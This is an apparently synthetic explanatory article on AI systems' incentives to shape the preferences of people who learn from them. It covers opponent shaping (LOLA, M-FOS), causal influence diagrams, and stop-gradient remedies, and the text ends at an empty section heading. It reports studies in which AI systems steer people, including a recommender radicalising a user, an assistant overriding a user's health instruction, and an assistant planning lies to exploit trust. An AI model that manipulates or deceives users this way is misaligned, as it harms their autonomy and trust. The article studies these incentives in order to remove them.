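# Preventing AI systems from shaping human learners: stop-gradients, myopic objectives and influence penalties

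## How an AI system can shape someone who learns from it

Developers train many AI systems on people's reactions to them, such as what people click, which answers they rate highly, and whether they come back. Such a system can raise its score by serving people better or by changing them so that they become easier to please. Machine learning researchers have proposed several ways to remove the gain from changing people, all of which depend on an account of where that gain comes from.

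*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case in which Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it scored better by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging good habits. By that measure, the best policy is to ignore her first instruction and support her in eating badly. Alice ends up satisfied and her high ratings are sincere, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made her original request.

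The objective can reward the assistant for changing Alice's mind, even though nobody wrote that goal into it. This happens because the assistant's behaviour affects what she comes to like, and her later ratings depend on what she likes.

### The LOLA objective

The usual mathematical model has two parties, a system and a learner that updates in response to it. Each has numerical parameters that determine its behavior, written $\theta^1$ for the system and $\theta^2$ for the learner. Each also has a loss, a number that is high when things go badly for that party, and both losses depend on both sets of parameters. In Alice's case, $\theta^1$ would be the weights of the assistant's neural network, $\theta^2$ would represent her tastes and habits, and the system's loss $L^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ would be low when she gives high ratings.

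Gradient descent means changing the parameters, over and over, by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A learner who does this while treating the other party as a fixed part of the surroundings is a "naive learner". Its next step is easy to write down:

$$\Delta\theta^2 = -\alpha\,\nabla_2 L^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

Here $\nabla_2$ is the gradient with respect to the learner's parameters and $\alpha$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. This expression is the learner's predicted update. It contains $\theta^1$, so what the learner learns next depends on how the system behaves now.

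Ordinary training lowers $L^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ with the learner held where it is. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed evaluating the system's loss after the learner's predicted update instead:

$$L^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$$

The method, called LOLA, started a line of work on opponent shaping, which means choosing one's behaviour partly for its effect on how another agent learns. The word "opponent" is a little misleading, since the other agent can equally be a partner or a user.

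If the update is small, the objective is roughly $L^1 + \nabla_2 L^1\cdot\Delta\theta^2$. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, differentiate this with respect to the system's parameters and get three terms:

$$\underbrace{\nabla_1 L^1}_{\text{own gradient}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\nabla_{21}L^1)^{\mathsf T}\,\Delta\theta^2}_{\text{anticipation}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\nabla_1\Delta\theta^2)^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_2L^1}_{\text{shaping}}$$

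The symbol $\nabla_{21}$ means differentiating once with respect to each party's parameters. The own gradient gives the change that would reduce the system's loss if the learner's parameters stayed fixed. The anticipation term takes the learner's next step as given and adjusts to it. The shaping term comes from differentiating through the predicted update. It multiplies how much a change in the system's behaviour would alter the learner's step by how much the system's loss depends on the learner's updated parameters.

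Foerster and colleagues wrote their version with rewards to maximise, and left out the anticipation term because they were interested in shaping. Letcher and colleagues put the term back.

A toy game from the same paper by Letcher and colleagues separates the three terms. Two people sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways and push with forces $x$ and $y$. Their losses are $(x+y)^2-2x$ and $(x+y)^2-2y$. The squared term is a shared cost for working against each other, and the subtracted term rewards each rider for pedalling forwards. When $x+y=1$, neither rider gains by changing their force alone. If the first rider is the AI system, the second is the learner, and both forces are 0.5, the system's own gradient is zero. The learner's gradient is also zero, so its predicted update and the anticipation term are zero, but the shaping term is $-4\alpha$.

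Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and the first rider pushes harder, at 0.6. If the partner stayed at 0.5, the first rider's loss would rise from 0 to 0.01. But the partner's predicted update lowers $y$ to 0.48, which brings the first rider's loss to about −0.034. The push lowers the first rider's loss only because of what the partner learns from it. Letcher and colleagues show that if both riders apply the same rule, each pushing in the expectation that the other will yield, the riders can settle only at points where both are worse off. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

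### Equals and weaker learners

Foerster and colleagues developed opponent shaping to get self-interested agents to cooperate, not out of concern about manipulation. Their main test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Both get −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting is always better within a single round, and naive learners who play repeatedly end up defecting nearly all the time.

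Two LOLA agents mostly learn tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Tit-for-tat shapes the other player because defecting now means losing cooperation next round, so that player's own gradient starts to point towards cooperation. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce the mechanism to the rule that an agent should make actions that benefit the other party more likely when their dealings so far have gone well for the agent, and less likely when they have gone badly. They prove that LOLA follows a version of this rule, under some assumptions about how the policies are built.

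When both sides answer exploitation in this way, neither can keep exploiting the other, and the main gain left is the one they share, from −2 up to −1. A naive learner offers no such resistance. It follows the slope of its own loss wherever the other party has tilted it. How badly this goes for the learner depends on how far ahead the shaper looks. LOLA looks one update ahead. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, built a shaper, M-FOS, that optimises its total reward over a hundred of the learner's updates. The average rewards per round were:

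| Pairing | First player | Second player | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | −1.99 | −1.99 | Foerster and colleagues |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 | Foerster and colleagues |
| LOLA and naive learner | −1.28 | −1.54 | Foerster and colleagues |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 | Lu and colleagues |
| M-FOS and naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 | Lu and colleagues |

A naive learner paired with LOLA scores lower than LOLA but higher than it would against another naive learner, so being shaped by a stronger party is not always a loss. It is a loss against M-FOS, which plays tit-for-tat until the learner has become cooperative, then alternates between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner's small gradient steps are too slow to adapt to these switches, and it averages −2.14, which is worse than it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

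Equal foresight does not guarantee a good result either. In the game of chicken, two players drive at each other and each lose 100 points if they collide. Lu and colleagues found that two LOLA agents averaged about −86, because each drove straight on to force the other to swerve. The result also depends on how much the players' interests overlap. In experiments with language models, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*) found that a shaper took nearly everything from a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma (3.96 points a round against 0.10, on a different scale of pay-offs), but brought both players to the better outcome in a game that rewards coordination.

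A person using an assistant is probably closer to the naive learner than to the equal. The developers optimise the system over many conversations, while the user adjusts to it as they go, usually without knowing what the system's training rewards. Their interests overlap, often a good deal, but Alice's case shows that they can diverge exactly where her preferences are open to change.

### People are not gradient learners

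The model above is an idealisation, because a person does not run gradient descent and Alice has no known vector $\theta^2$, written-down loss or learning rate. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, say that nobody knows the functional form of human learning. It may resemble approximate Bayesian inference (revising beliefs in proportion to the evidence), use something like gradient information, ignore part of what the person sees, or carry a systematic bias. They fitted a model of learning to demonstrations by people who were getting used to an unfamiliar robot, rather than assuming one.

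Even between artificial agents, LOLA does worse when it has to infer the other learner's parameters from behaviour. In the Coin Game, a small grid world where cooperating means picking up coins of one's own colour, LOLA agents that could read each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time. When Foerster and colleagues made them infer the parameters, the figure fell to about 60%. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that LOLA produces different updates for networks that behave identically but have different weights. If a system has only a person's behaviour to go on, the LOLA update is therefore not well defined until someone chooses how to represent the person. Willi and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, add that LOLA assumes a learning rate for the other party, which may differ from the real one, and that its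 prediction is inconsistent unless the other party is a naive learner.

These are good reasons not to trust the equation for the size or direction of an effect on a real user, but weaker reasons to think the effect is absent. M-FOS had no model of how its partner learned and took no derivatives through the partner's updates. It tried policies across many rounds of the partner's learning, and training kept those that scored well. Training rewards shaping only if the system's behaviour affects what the learner becomes and the training signal reflects what the learner has become. Neither condition requires gradient descent. The LOLA gradient is useful because it isolates the gain from shaping in a separate term, whereas in most real systems that gain is mixed in with everything else.

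### Influence and incentive

An AI system can influence a person without having any incentive to do so, and most of the argument over remedies depends on distinguishing influence from the incentive to influence. Any assistant that answers a question changes what the user believes. Tian and colleagues make the same point about robots, whose actions are inevitably part of the experience people learn from.

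*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines an incentive for a behaviour as present to the extent that the behaviour would improve the system's performance on its training measure. The system may still not learn the behaviour, because it lacks the capacity, trains for too short a time, or is trained with a method that never connects the behaviour with the improved performance. In the last case, the incentive stays hidden until somebody changes the method.

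*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the idea in causal terms, using the example of a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and also through the user's opinions, because a user with more polarised opinions may click more predictably. The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on the user's opinions if it can change its own score by influencing them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes this incentive as requiring both the ability and a motive to influence.

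The shaping term is the product of two factors. The first, $\nabla_1\Delta\theta^2$, is the ability: how much the system's behaviour changes what the learner learns. The second, $\nabla_2L^1$, is the motive: how much the system's loss depends on what the learner becomes. If either factor is zero, the shaping term is zero. For example, a tutoring program has plenty of ability to affect what a student learns, but it has no motive to shape the student's later tastes if its reward depends only on whether today's explanation was correct.

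Carroll and colleagues use a broader test, under which a policy influences someone if that person's preferences, beliefs and so on develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The system has an incentive to influence them if every optimal policy does so. By this test the tutoring program has such an incentive, because any good explanation changes the student. The test helps predict when influence will occur, but the narrower sense is a better guide to removing an incentive, because a developer can remove what the system gains from the influence.

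Krueger and colleagues note that removing an AI system's incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still happen by accident. It also doesn't give the system a reason to preserve people's preferences as they are. They think this is often better, since people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

Four remedies try to break the link between a learner's change and a system's reward, or to outweigh it. Developers can block the gradient through the learner's predicted update, which removes the shaping term. They can score outcomes as if the system had not affected the learner. They can reward only the current step or episode, so that any gain from changing the learner comes too late to count. Or they can leave the gain in place and penalize the system for how far it moves the learner. Anyone choosing among these remedies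 needs to know how much each one reduces the system's helpfulness, since teaching and good advice also work by changing people. They also need to know how the incentive to shape the learner can return under each remedy after it seems to have gone.

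## Finding the routes by which influence on the learner is rewarded

The four remedies act at different points between a change in the learner and the system's reward, so a developer has to know how that change affects the reward before choosing a remedy. Developers usually work this out by drawing a causal diagram of the system's actions, the learner and the reward, then tracing the paths that lead from the actions through the learner to the reward.

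### Bob and the conspiracy content

Researchers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function stays the same throughout, which is awkward if it stands for the wishes of a person who changes. Carroll and colleagues therefore define a dynamic-reward MDP, or DR-MDP:

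$$M=\langle \mathcal S,\ \Theta,\ \mathcal A,\ \mathcal T,\ \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta}\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of states of the outside world, $\mathcal A$ is the set of actions, and the new element, $\Theta$, is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how the person judges the system, such as preferences, beliefs or mood. The transition rule $\mathcal T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the joint probability of the world's and the person's next states, so an action can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same action can score well under one state and badly under another.

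In the example that Carroll and colleagues use most, the outside world has a single state, so only Bob changes. At each step the AI system either shows him conspiracy content or does nothing. The content makes him a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the system's actions like this:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
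|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and scores each step as the person he is at the time. Compared with doing nothing throughout, showing him the content lowers the system's score by 110 points in the first step and raises it by 90 in every later one, so the system gets a higher total by showing it if the score covers at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues call this objective "real-time reward". They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks implicitly use it, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

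No policy is best by both of Bob's standards, since natural Bob never wants the content and influenced Bob always does. The pay-offs don't determine which Bob's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues give the same pay-offs to Diana, who doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercise when she is tired, but wants the nudges once she feels energised. The two cases are mathematically identical, so no general formula will satisfy someone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. Tracing the paths shows where influence earns reward, but someone still has to judge whether the influence is welcome.

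### Drawing the diagram and marking the paths

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for the quantities that its training maximises, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node means that the system can observe that thing when it chooses. For a system that deals with people, the procedure goes roughly as follows:

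1. Draw a node for each action the system takes, over as many steps as its training or its developers' product decisions take into account.
2. Draw the learner's state before and after each action as separate nodes. The system can affect what the person will think next, but not what they thought already.
3. Draw a node for everything that earns the system reward, such as clicks, ratings or a reward model's score. Include any figure the developers use to choose between versions, such as how many users return after a month.
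4. Add the arrows, then mark every path that runs forwards from an action, through a later state of the learner, to a reward.

In Bob's diagram, each action has one arrow to the reward for that step and another to Bob's next state. Each of Bob's states also has an arrow to the reward for the same step. The first marked path therefore runs from the system's first action to Bob's second state and then to the second reward.

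Real systems have less obvious paths. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, warn that leaving a person's preferences out of the reward function is not enough if those preferences interact with something the function includes. For instance, a video service might reward its recommender only for hours watched, but how long people watch depends on their tastes, so the recommender can earn more reward by changing those tastes.

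Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. The part of the path before the variable represents the agent's ability to influence it, and the part after represents the motive, so removing either part breaks the path.

The definition behind this criterion is a counterfactual. Call the learner's state $X$ and the system's total score $\mathcal U$. Let $\mathcal U_{X_d}$ be the score the system would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under some action $d$, while the direct effects of the system's actual action stayed the same. The system has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, given what it observes,

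$$\mathbb E[\,\mathcal U_{X_d}\,]\neq \mathbb E[\,\mathcal U\,]$$

under every optimal policy.

Suppose the system is scored over three steps, and the optimal choice is to show Bob the content at each step. It earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Suppose instead that all three actions stay the same, but at the second step Bob is in the state he would have been in if the system had done nothing at the first. He scores the second showing at −100 instead of 100, and the total falls to −100. The first action's direct effect on the reward hasn't changed, so the whole 200-point difference comes from its effect on Bob.

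This test shows only that the score depends on Bob, not that the system has a reason to manipulate him. If the score covers only two steps, the system does best by leaving him alone, which earns 20 points. But if Bob had nonetheless become a conspiracy theorist after the first step, the total would be −90, so the system still has a control incentive on his state, in this case to keep him as he is.

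A path shows only that an incentive is possible. If Bob scored the content the same way in both states, the system would gain nothing by changing him, though a cautious developer might well have drawn the arrow anyway. The absence of a path is more informative, because it rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that the same graphical criteria apply to a formal definition of intention. So if the diagram is right, a system with no path through the learner also cannot be changing the learner intentionally in that sense.

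Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the developer has to know what causes what to apply their criterion, though they note that much of the causal structure follows from how the developer designed the system and its objective. The criterion also can't compare the strength of two incentives, and it covers only one decision. For a system that acts repeatedly, an analyst can treat the choice of a whole policy as the single decision, or fix the later actions in advance, as in the calculation for Bob.

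The criterion also picks out variables that nobody minds the system pursuing. In Everitt and colleagues' recommender example, clicks and the user's opinions both lie on a path, but the designers want the system to pursue clicks. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the state, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is both hard to define a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. Paths that run through delicate parts of the state are the ones to worry about.

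### How training can exploit a path

Whether a system comes to exploit a path depends on how its developers train and select it.

Training can differentiate through a model of the learner's update, as LOLA does. Blocking that derivative with a stop-gradient deletes the shaping term.

Training can instead add up rewards over a period in which the learner updates several times. Each action then gets credit for later rewards, including those that result from how the action changed the learner. M-FOS worked this way, and so does a recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximise a user's clicks over months.

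An outer loop can also reward influence that training itself does not. Suppose a company trains several versions of an assistant, compares them on live users for a quarter, and keeps the one with the best retention. If one version happens to make its users easier to please, the comparison favours it. Krueger and colleagues produced this effect by adding an outer loop to AI learners whose own objective counted only the present step.

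The remedies differ in which of these they reach:

| Remedy | Derivative through a predicted update | Rewards summed over several learner updates | Selection by an outer loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-gradient | Removes the shaping term | No effect | No effect |
| Scoring as if the learner had not been changed | Removes the gain | Removes the gain if the estimate of the unchanged learner is right | Works only if the outer loop uses the same score |
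| Rewarding only the current step or episode | Removes the gain if the score stops before the learner updates | Removes the gain if the score stops before the learner updates | No effect if the outer loop compares longer-term results |
| Influence penalty | Offsets the gain if the penalty is large enough | Offsets the gain if the penalty is large enough | Works only if the outer loop counts the penalty |

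### Shaping without a derivative

A stop-gradient has the narrowest reach, and a short piece of algebra shows why. Suppose a system plays many rounds with a learner that updates along the way. Write $J$ for the system's total reward, $a_\tau$ for its action in round $\tau$, and $o_\tau$ for what it observes before acting. The probability of any particular history is a product of factors. Some of them are the system's own choices, $\pi(a_\tau\mid o_\tau)$, which depend on its parameters $\theta^1$. The rest describe the learner's moves and updates. These respond to what the system did, not to its parameters directly, so they don't contain $\theta^1$ and they vanish when one differentiates the logarithm of the product. That leaves

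$$\nabla_{\theta^1}\,\mathbb E[J]=\mathbb E\Big[\,J\sum_\tau \nabla_{\theta^1}\log \pi(a_\tau\mid o_\tau)\Big]$$

This is the basic policy gradient of reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when high total rewards follow them. The learner's updates affect the result only through $J$, so there is no derivative of a predicted update for a stop-gradient to block. But if $J$ includes rewards from after the learner has changed, the formula still credits those rewards to the actions that changed it.

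Garcia Segura and colleagues used PPO, a descendant of this method, to train a language model as a shaper. Both players were copies of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model, and each chose its moves by producing a single token. A trial consisted of five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive learner updated after every episode to increase its reward per episode, while the shaper updated only after the whole trial, on its total reward across all five episodes. The shaper's prompt contained the last pair of moves and a running count of each outcome in the trial. The shaper had no access to the learner's weights or learning rule.

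After training, each pair played 100 games. The average rewards per round, next to those of two naive learners trained together, were:

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
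| Cooperative prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In matching pennies, one player wins a point when the two coins match and the other wins when they differ. A learner that chose heads or tails at random would average zero whatever its partner did, but the learner paired with the shaper became almost entirely predictable. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting stag together, but hunting hare is safer. Nine in ten pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hare, whereas the shaper got its partner to hunt stag every time.

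The most useful comparison is between the two versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the learner's pay-offs were the same. In the cooperative version, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, and the learner's average pay-off rose from 0.10 to 2.86. The shaper influenced the learner by the same route in both games, and whether the learner gained depended on which outcomes the shaper was rewarded for.

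The shaper's extra information didn't explain its success. When a naive learner received the running count for the current episode, the results in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies barely changed. In chicken it did better at first, but that advantage reversed when its opponent started with different habits. However, the count restarted with each episode, and the learner still maximised its reward one episode at a time, so the test doesn't show whether shaping needs the longer memory, the longer objective or both. We therefore can't conclude that a shorter objective alone would prevent shaping. The experiments also cover only one small model choosing between two fixed moves, and shaping may work quite differently in open conversation.

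### Evidence from people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether a machine could learn to steer people's choices. The researchers first recorded volunteers doing an ordinary version of a task and trained a small recurrent neural network to predict their choices. This kind of network carries an internal memory from one trial to the next. They then froze the network's weights and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. The network's memory still changed over the trials, much as a person's expectations would. Finally, they tested the adversary on new volunteers.

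In the simplest task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a small reward. The adversary tried to make people prefer one square, the target. Before each choice, it decided which squares would earn a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session. The 157 people who faced it chose the target 70% of the time, whereas one might expect 50% with equal rewards. In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target until the player settled on it, then assigned the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square and see them.

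The adversary did slightly worse on people than on the network, where it reached 76%. Its success depended on having a good model of the learner. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it steered the model of human players to the target only 58% of the time.

In a second task, people had to press a key for a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and received no information about how each person was doing. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare symbols appeared at random.

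In both of these tasks, Dezfouli and colleagues rewarded the adversary directly for steering people. Their trust game comes closer to the problem of unintended incentives. In each of ten rounds, a human investor receives 20 units and sends some of them to a trustee. The experimenters triple that amount, and the trustee decides how much to send back. One adversary played the trustee and was rewarded only for its own earnings, not for winning trust. It learned to repay generously in early rounds, cut its repayments sharply later, and return nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 human partners than a trustee that repaid at random.

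Another adversary was penalized for any gap between the two players' total earnings. With its 155 partners, the gap was significantly smaller than under either the selfish or the random trustee. It also began by building trust. An investor who sends fewer than five units stays ahead even if the trustee keeps everything, so earnings could not be equal until people invested more. The selfish and fairness-seeking adversaries were both rewarded for changing what people expected of them, and a causal influence diagram would have the same path for each. The experiments tracked choices within one short session, so they show that people can be steered in the moment but not whether any change lasts.

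Later studies support this. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) ran a competition between academic teams to test whether quantitative models of choice can shape people's behaviour better than qualitative psychological principles can. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, they report that the model-based approach was the most successful in their task.

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, studied 25 teams of three students who answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. Each round, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted, and the team scored the points it had given to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was correct 75% of the time. For the next 15, it planned when to lie using a model of how the team's trust changed. When it lied, it backed the wrong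 answer given by the member who had been most accurate so far. This lowered the teams' scores, and a planner using a neural network trained on the teams' behaviour lowered them more than one using a simpler psychological model. The students gave the assistant fewer points as its mistakes accumulated, but the planner had allowed for that loss of trust when choosing its lies.

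## Stopping the gradient through the learner's predicted update

Some systems train using an explicit model of how the learner will change. In these systems, the incentive to steer the learner comes from the shaping term, which a developer can delete with one line of code.

The line is a stop-gradient. It passes a number on unchanged, but the software treats the number as a constant when it computes derivatives. PyTorch has the operation under the name `detach` and TensorFlow under `stop_gradient`, and papers often write it as $\bot$. Wrapping it around the predicted update in the LOLA objective gives

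$$L^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2+\bot\Delta\theta^2)$$

The value of this expression is the same as before, but its gradient has only two terms, the own gradient and the anticipation term. The system still forecasts the learner's next step and adjusts to it. It gets no credit for changing that step. In code, one update looks like this:

```
step = -alpha * grad(L2(theta1, theta2), theta2)   # predicted update
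step = stop_gradient(step)                         # keep value, drop derivative
loss = L1(theta1, theta2 + step)
theta1 = theta1 - alpha * grad(loss, theta1)
```

Without the second line, this is LOLA. The approximate objective, $L^1+\nabla_2L^1\cdot\Delta\theta^2$, contains two factors that a developer could detach. Detaching the predicted update $\Delta\theta^2$ removes the shaping term. Detaching $\nabla_2L^1$ instead, as Foerster and colleagues did in the original LOLA, removes the anticipation term and leaves the shaping term in place. A stop-gradient in the training code therefore doesn't by itself show that the system is free of the incentive.

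The method is older than LOLA. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, proposed that a player respond to a forecast of the other player's strategy, instead of the current one, to help learning converge. Suppose one player's loss is $xy$ and the other's is $-xy$. With ordinary gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves the players about 0.5% further from the equilibrium at zero. If both players forecast, each step moves them about 0.5% closer. Zhang and Lesser proved that in games with two players and two actions, the strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. This holds even if only one of them forecasts, provided the forecast doesn't reach too far ahead.

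Letcher and colleagues named the method LookAhead and proved that, with small enough steps, it converges to nearby stable equilibria in a much wider class of games. They also argue that it models the situation more accurately than LOLA, because the other player can't react to the system's new parameters until the next step.

Demski (2019), in *Partial Agency*, connects stop-gradients with AI safety. He describes a system that optimises through one channel of influence and ignores another, and gives not manipulating humans as an example. He also worries that a training process that ignores a channel can't detect when a system starts to use it. With a stop-gradient, training neither rewards nor penalises steering, so it won't correct a system that steers the learner for some other reason.

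### The tandem game, worked through

The tandem game, in which the riders' losses are $(x+y)^2-2x$ and $(x+y)^2-2y$, shows how much the deleted term matters. Suppose the AI system controls $x$, a naive learner controls $y$, and both update simultaneously with a learning rate of 0.1. Letcher and colleagues did not report this pairing, but their formulas are enough to calculate the result by hand.

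Write $s$ for the sum $x+y$. The learner's gradient is $2(s-1)$, so its predicted update is $-0.2(s-1)$. The three terms of the system's gradient are:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Own gradient | $2(s-1)$ |
| Anticipation | $-0.4(s-1)$ |
| Shaping | $-0.4s$ |

Each rider moves by −0.1 times their gradient:

$$x \leftarrow x-0.16(s-1)+0.04s,\qquad y\leftarrow y-0.2(s-1)$$

Adding the two gives the change in the sum, which is $-0.36(s-1)+0.04s$. This is zero when $s=1.125$.

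The sum settles at $s=1.125$, but $x$ and $y$ keep changing. The learner's gradient there is 0.25, so $y$ falls by 0.025 at every step, and the system's $x$ rises by the same amount. The squared term in the losses stays constant, but these changes lower the system's loss by 0.05 a step and raise the learner's by 0.05. If both riders start at 0.5 with losses of zero, then after 100 steps the system's loss is about −4.83 and the learner's is about 5.11. The game doesn't limit how hard a rider can push, so this continues for as long as training does.

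The stop-gradient removes the $0.04s$ term from the system's step. The gap between $s$ and 1 then shrinks by 36% at each step. At $s=1$ both gradients are zero, so both riders stop. If they start at 0.5 each, neither moves.

If a developer instead detaches the wrong factor, as the original LOLA does, the sum settles at 1.111 and the learner moves back by 0.022 per step, which is nearly as bad as having no stop-gradient.

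### Turning the shaping down

A developer might hope to keep some of the benefits of shaping by weakening it. Letcher and colleagues define a partial stop-gradient for this. It splits the predicted update into a share $p$ that stays differentiable and a share $1-p$ that doesn't:

$$p\,\Delta\theta^2+(1-p)\,\bot\Delta\theta^2$$

The value is again unchanged, and the shaping term is multiplied by $p$. Setting $p=0$ gives LookAhead and $p=1$ gives LOLA.

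A fixed partial stop-gradient slows the transfer but doesn't end it. In the tandem game against a naive learner, the sum under one settles at $9/(9-p)$. With $p=0.1$ this is about 1.011, close to the harmless value of 1, but the learner still retreats by about 0.0022 a step, roughly one eleventh of the rate under full shaping.

Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, is Letcher and colleagues' method for choosing a new $p$ at every step. It applies two rules and takes the smaller result:

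1. If the shaping adjustment points broadly the same way as the LookAhead gradient, $p$ can be 1. If it points against that gradient, SOS reduces $p$ as far as necessary to keep the combined gradient on LookAhead's side.
2. If the players' own gradients are small, which happens near an equilibrium, SOS sets $p$ to their squared size. The shaping therefore fades out as the players approach a resting point.

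Letcher and colleagues tested SOS on two riders who both shape. They ran the tandem game 300 times with random starting forces near zero and a learning rate of 0.1. Two LOLA riders ended with an average loss of 4/9, and two SOS riders with an average of 0. The LOLA figure follows from the same algebra as above. When both riders shape, both gradients vanish at

$$x+y=\frac{1-2\alpha}{1-4\alpha}$$

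which is 4/3 when $\alpha=0.1$. The two losses then add up to 8/9.

SOS fixes a stability problem but doesn't safeguard against manipulation, because it leaves shaping at full strength wherever shaping doesn't interfere with convergence. Letcher and colleagues found that it learned almost the same strategies as LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma.

Giving up shaping can also put an agent at a disadvantage against agents that still shape. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested each pairing of LOLA and SOS in the tandem game, with 100 runs per pairing. Two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but a LOLA agent exploited an SOS agent. The choice of learning method thus becomes a prisoner's dilemma for the people who deploy the agents, and Hutter expects them to choose LOLA unless they coordinate. A company that detaches the update could therefore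 have its agent exploited by another company's agent, though not by an ordinary user.

### What the system can no longer learn

The clearest evidence of the drawback comes from the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Letcher and colleagues gave each player five parameters, which set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. These started at random values around one half. Losses counted for 4% less with each further round, and the researchers trained each method 300 times.

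Pairs of LookAhead agents mostly learned to defect, as naive learners do, with a loss of about 2 per round. LOLA and SOS pairs mostly learned tit-for-tat, with a loss of about 1. Tit-for-tat lowers an agent's loss by changing what the other player learns, and only the shaping term includes that effect in the agent's gradient. Foerster and colleagues likewise describe differentiating through the other player's learning step as crucial for tit-for-tat to emerge.

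Hutter's version of the ultimatum game shows a similar loss for the weaker side. A proposer divides $10 either evenly or 8–2 in their own favour, and a responder can reject the uneven split, which leaves both with nothing. Since $2 is better than nothing, a naive responder always learns to accept more often, and so does an SOS responder. A LOLA responder that assumes the proposer learns fast enough can instead learn to accept less often, using the risk of rejection to shape the proposer towards even splits.

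A stop-gradient would not necessarily make an assistant selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, players without shaping learn to defect because each player's own gradient favours defection and only the shaping term opposes it. If an assistant is rewarded for correct answers, its own gradient already favours helping, and removing the shaping term does not change that gradient.

The experiment also paired agents of the same kind, whereas a user is more like a naive learner facing a stronger party. In such pairings, shaping by LOLA helped a naive learner somewhat in Foerster and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, but the naive learner loses steadily in the tandem game. A stop-gradient removes helpful and harmful shaping alike, so whether it protects the learner or deprives it of a benefit depends on how far the two parties' interests overlap.

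For an assistant, stopping this gradient is likely to sacrifice benefits that come from changing the user. For example, a tutoring program might train on a model of how its student will improve and earn reward for the student's predicted skill after the lesson. Detaching the update holds that improvement fixed when the gradient is computed. The program can still learn to pick exercises that suit the predicted progress, but it gets no credit through the gradient for an explanation that would make the student learn faster.

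### Anticipation can still leave the learner worse off

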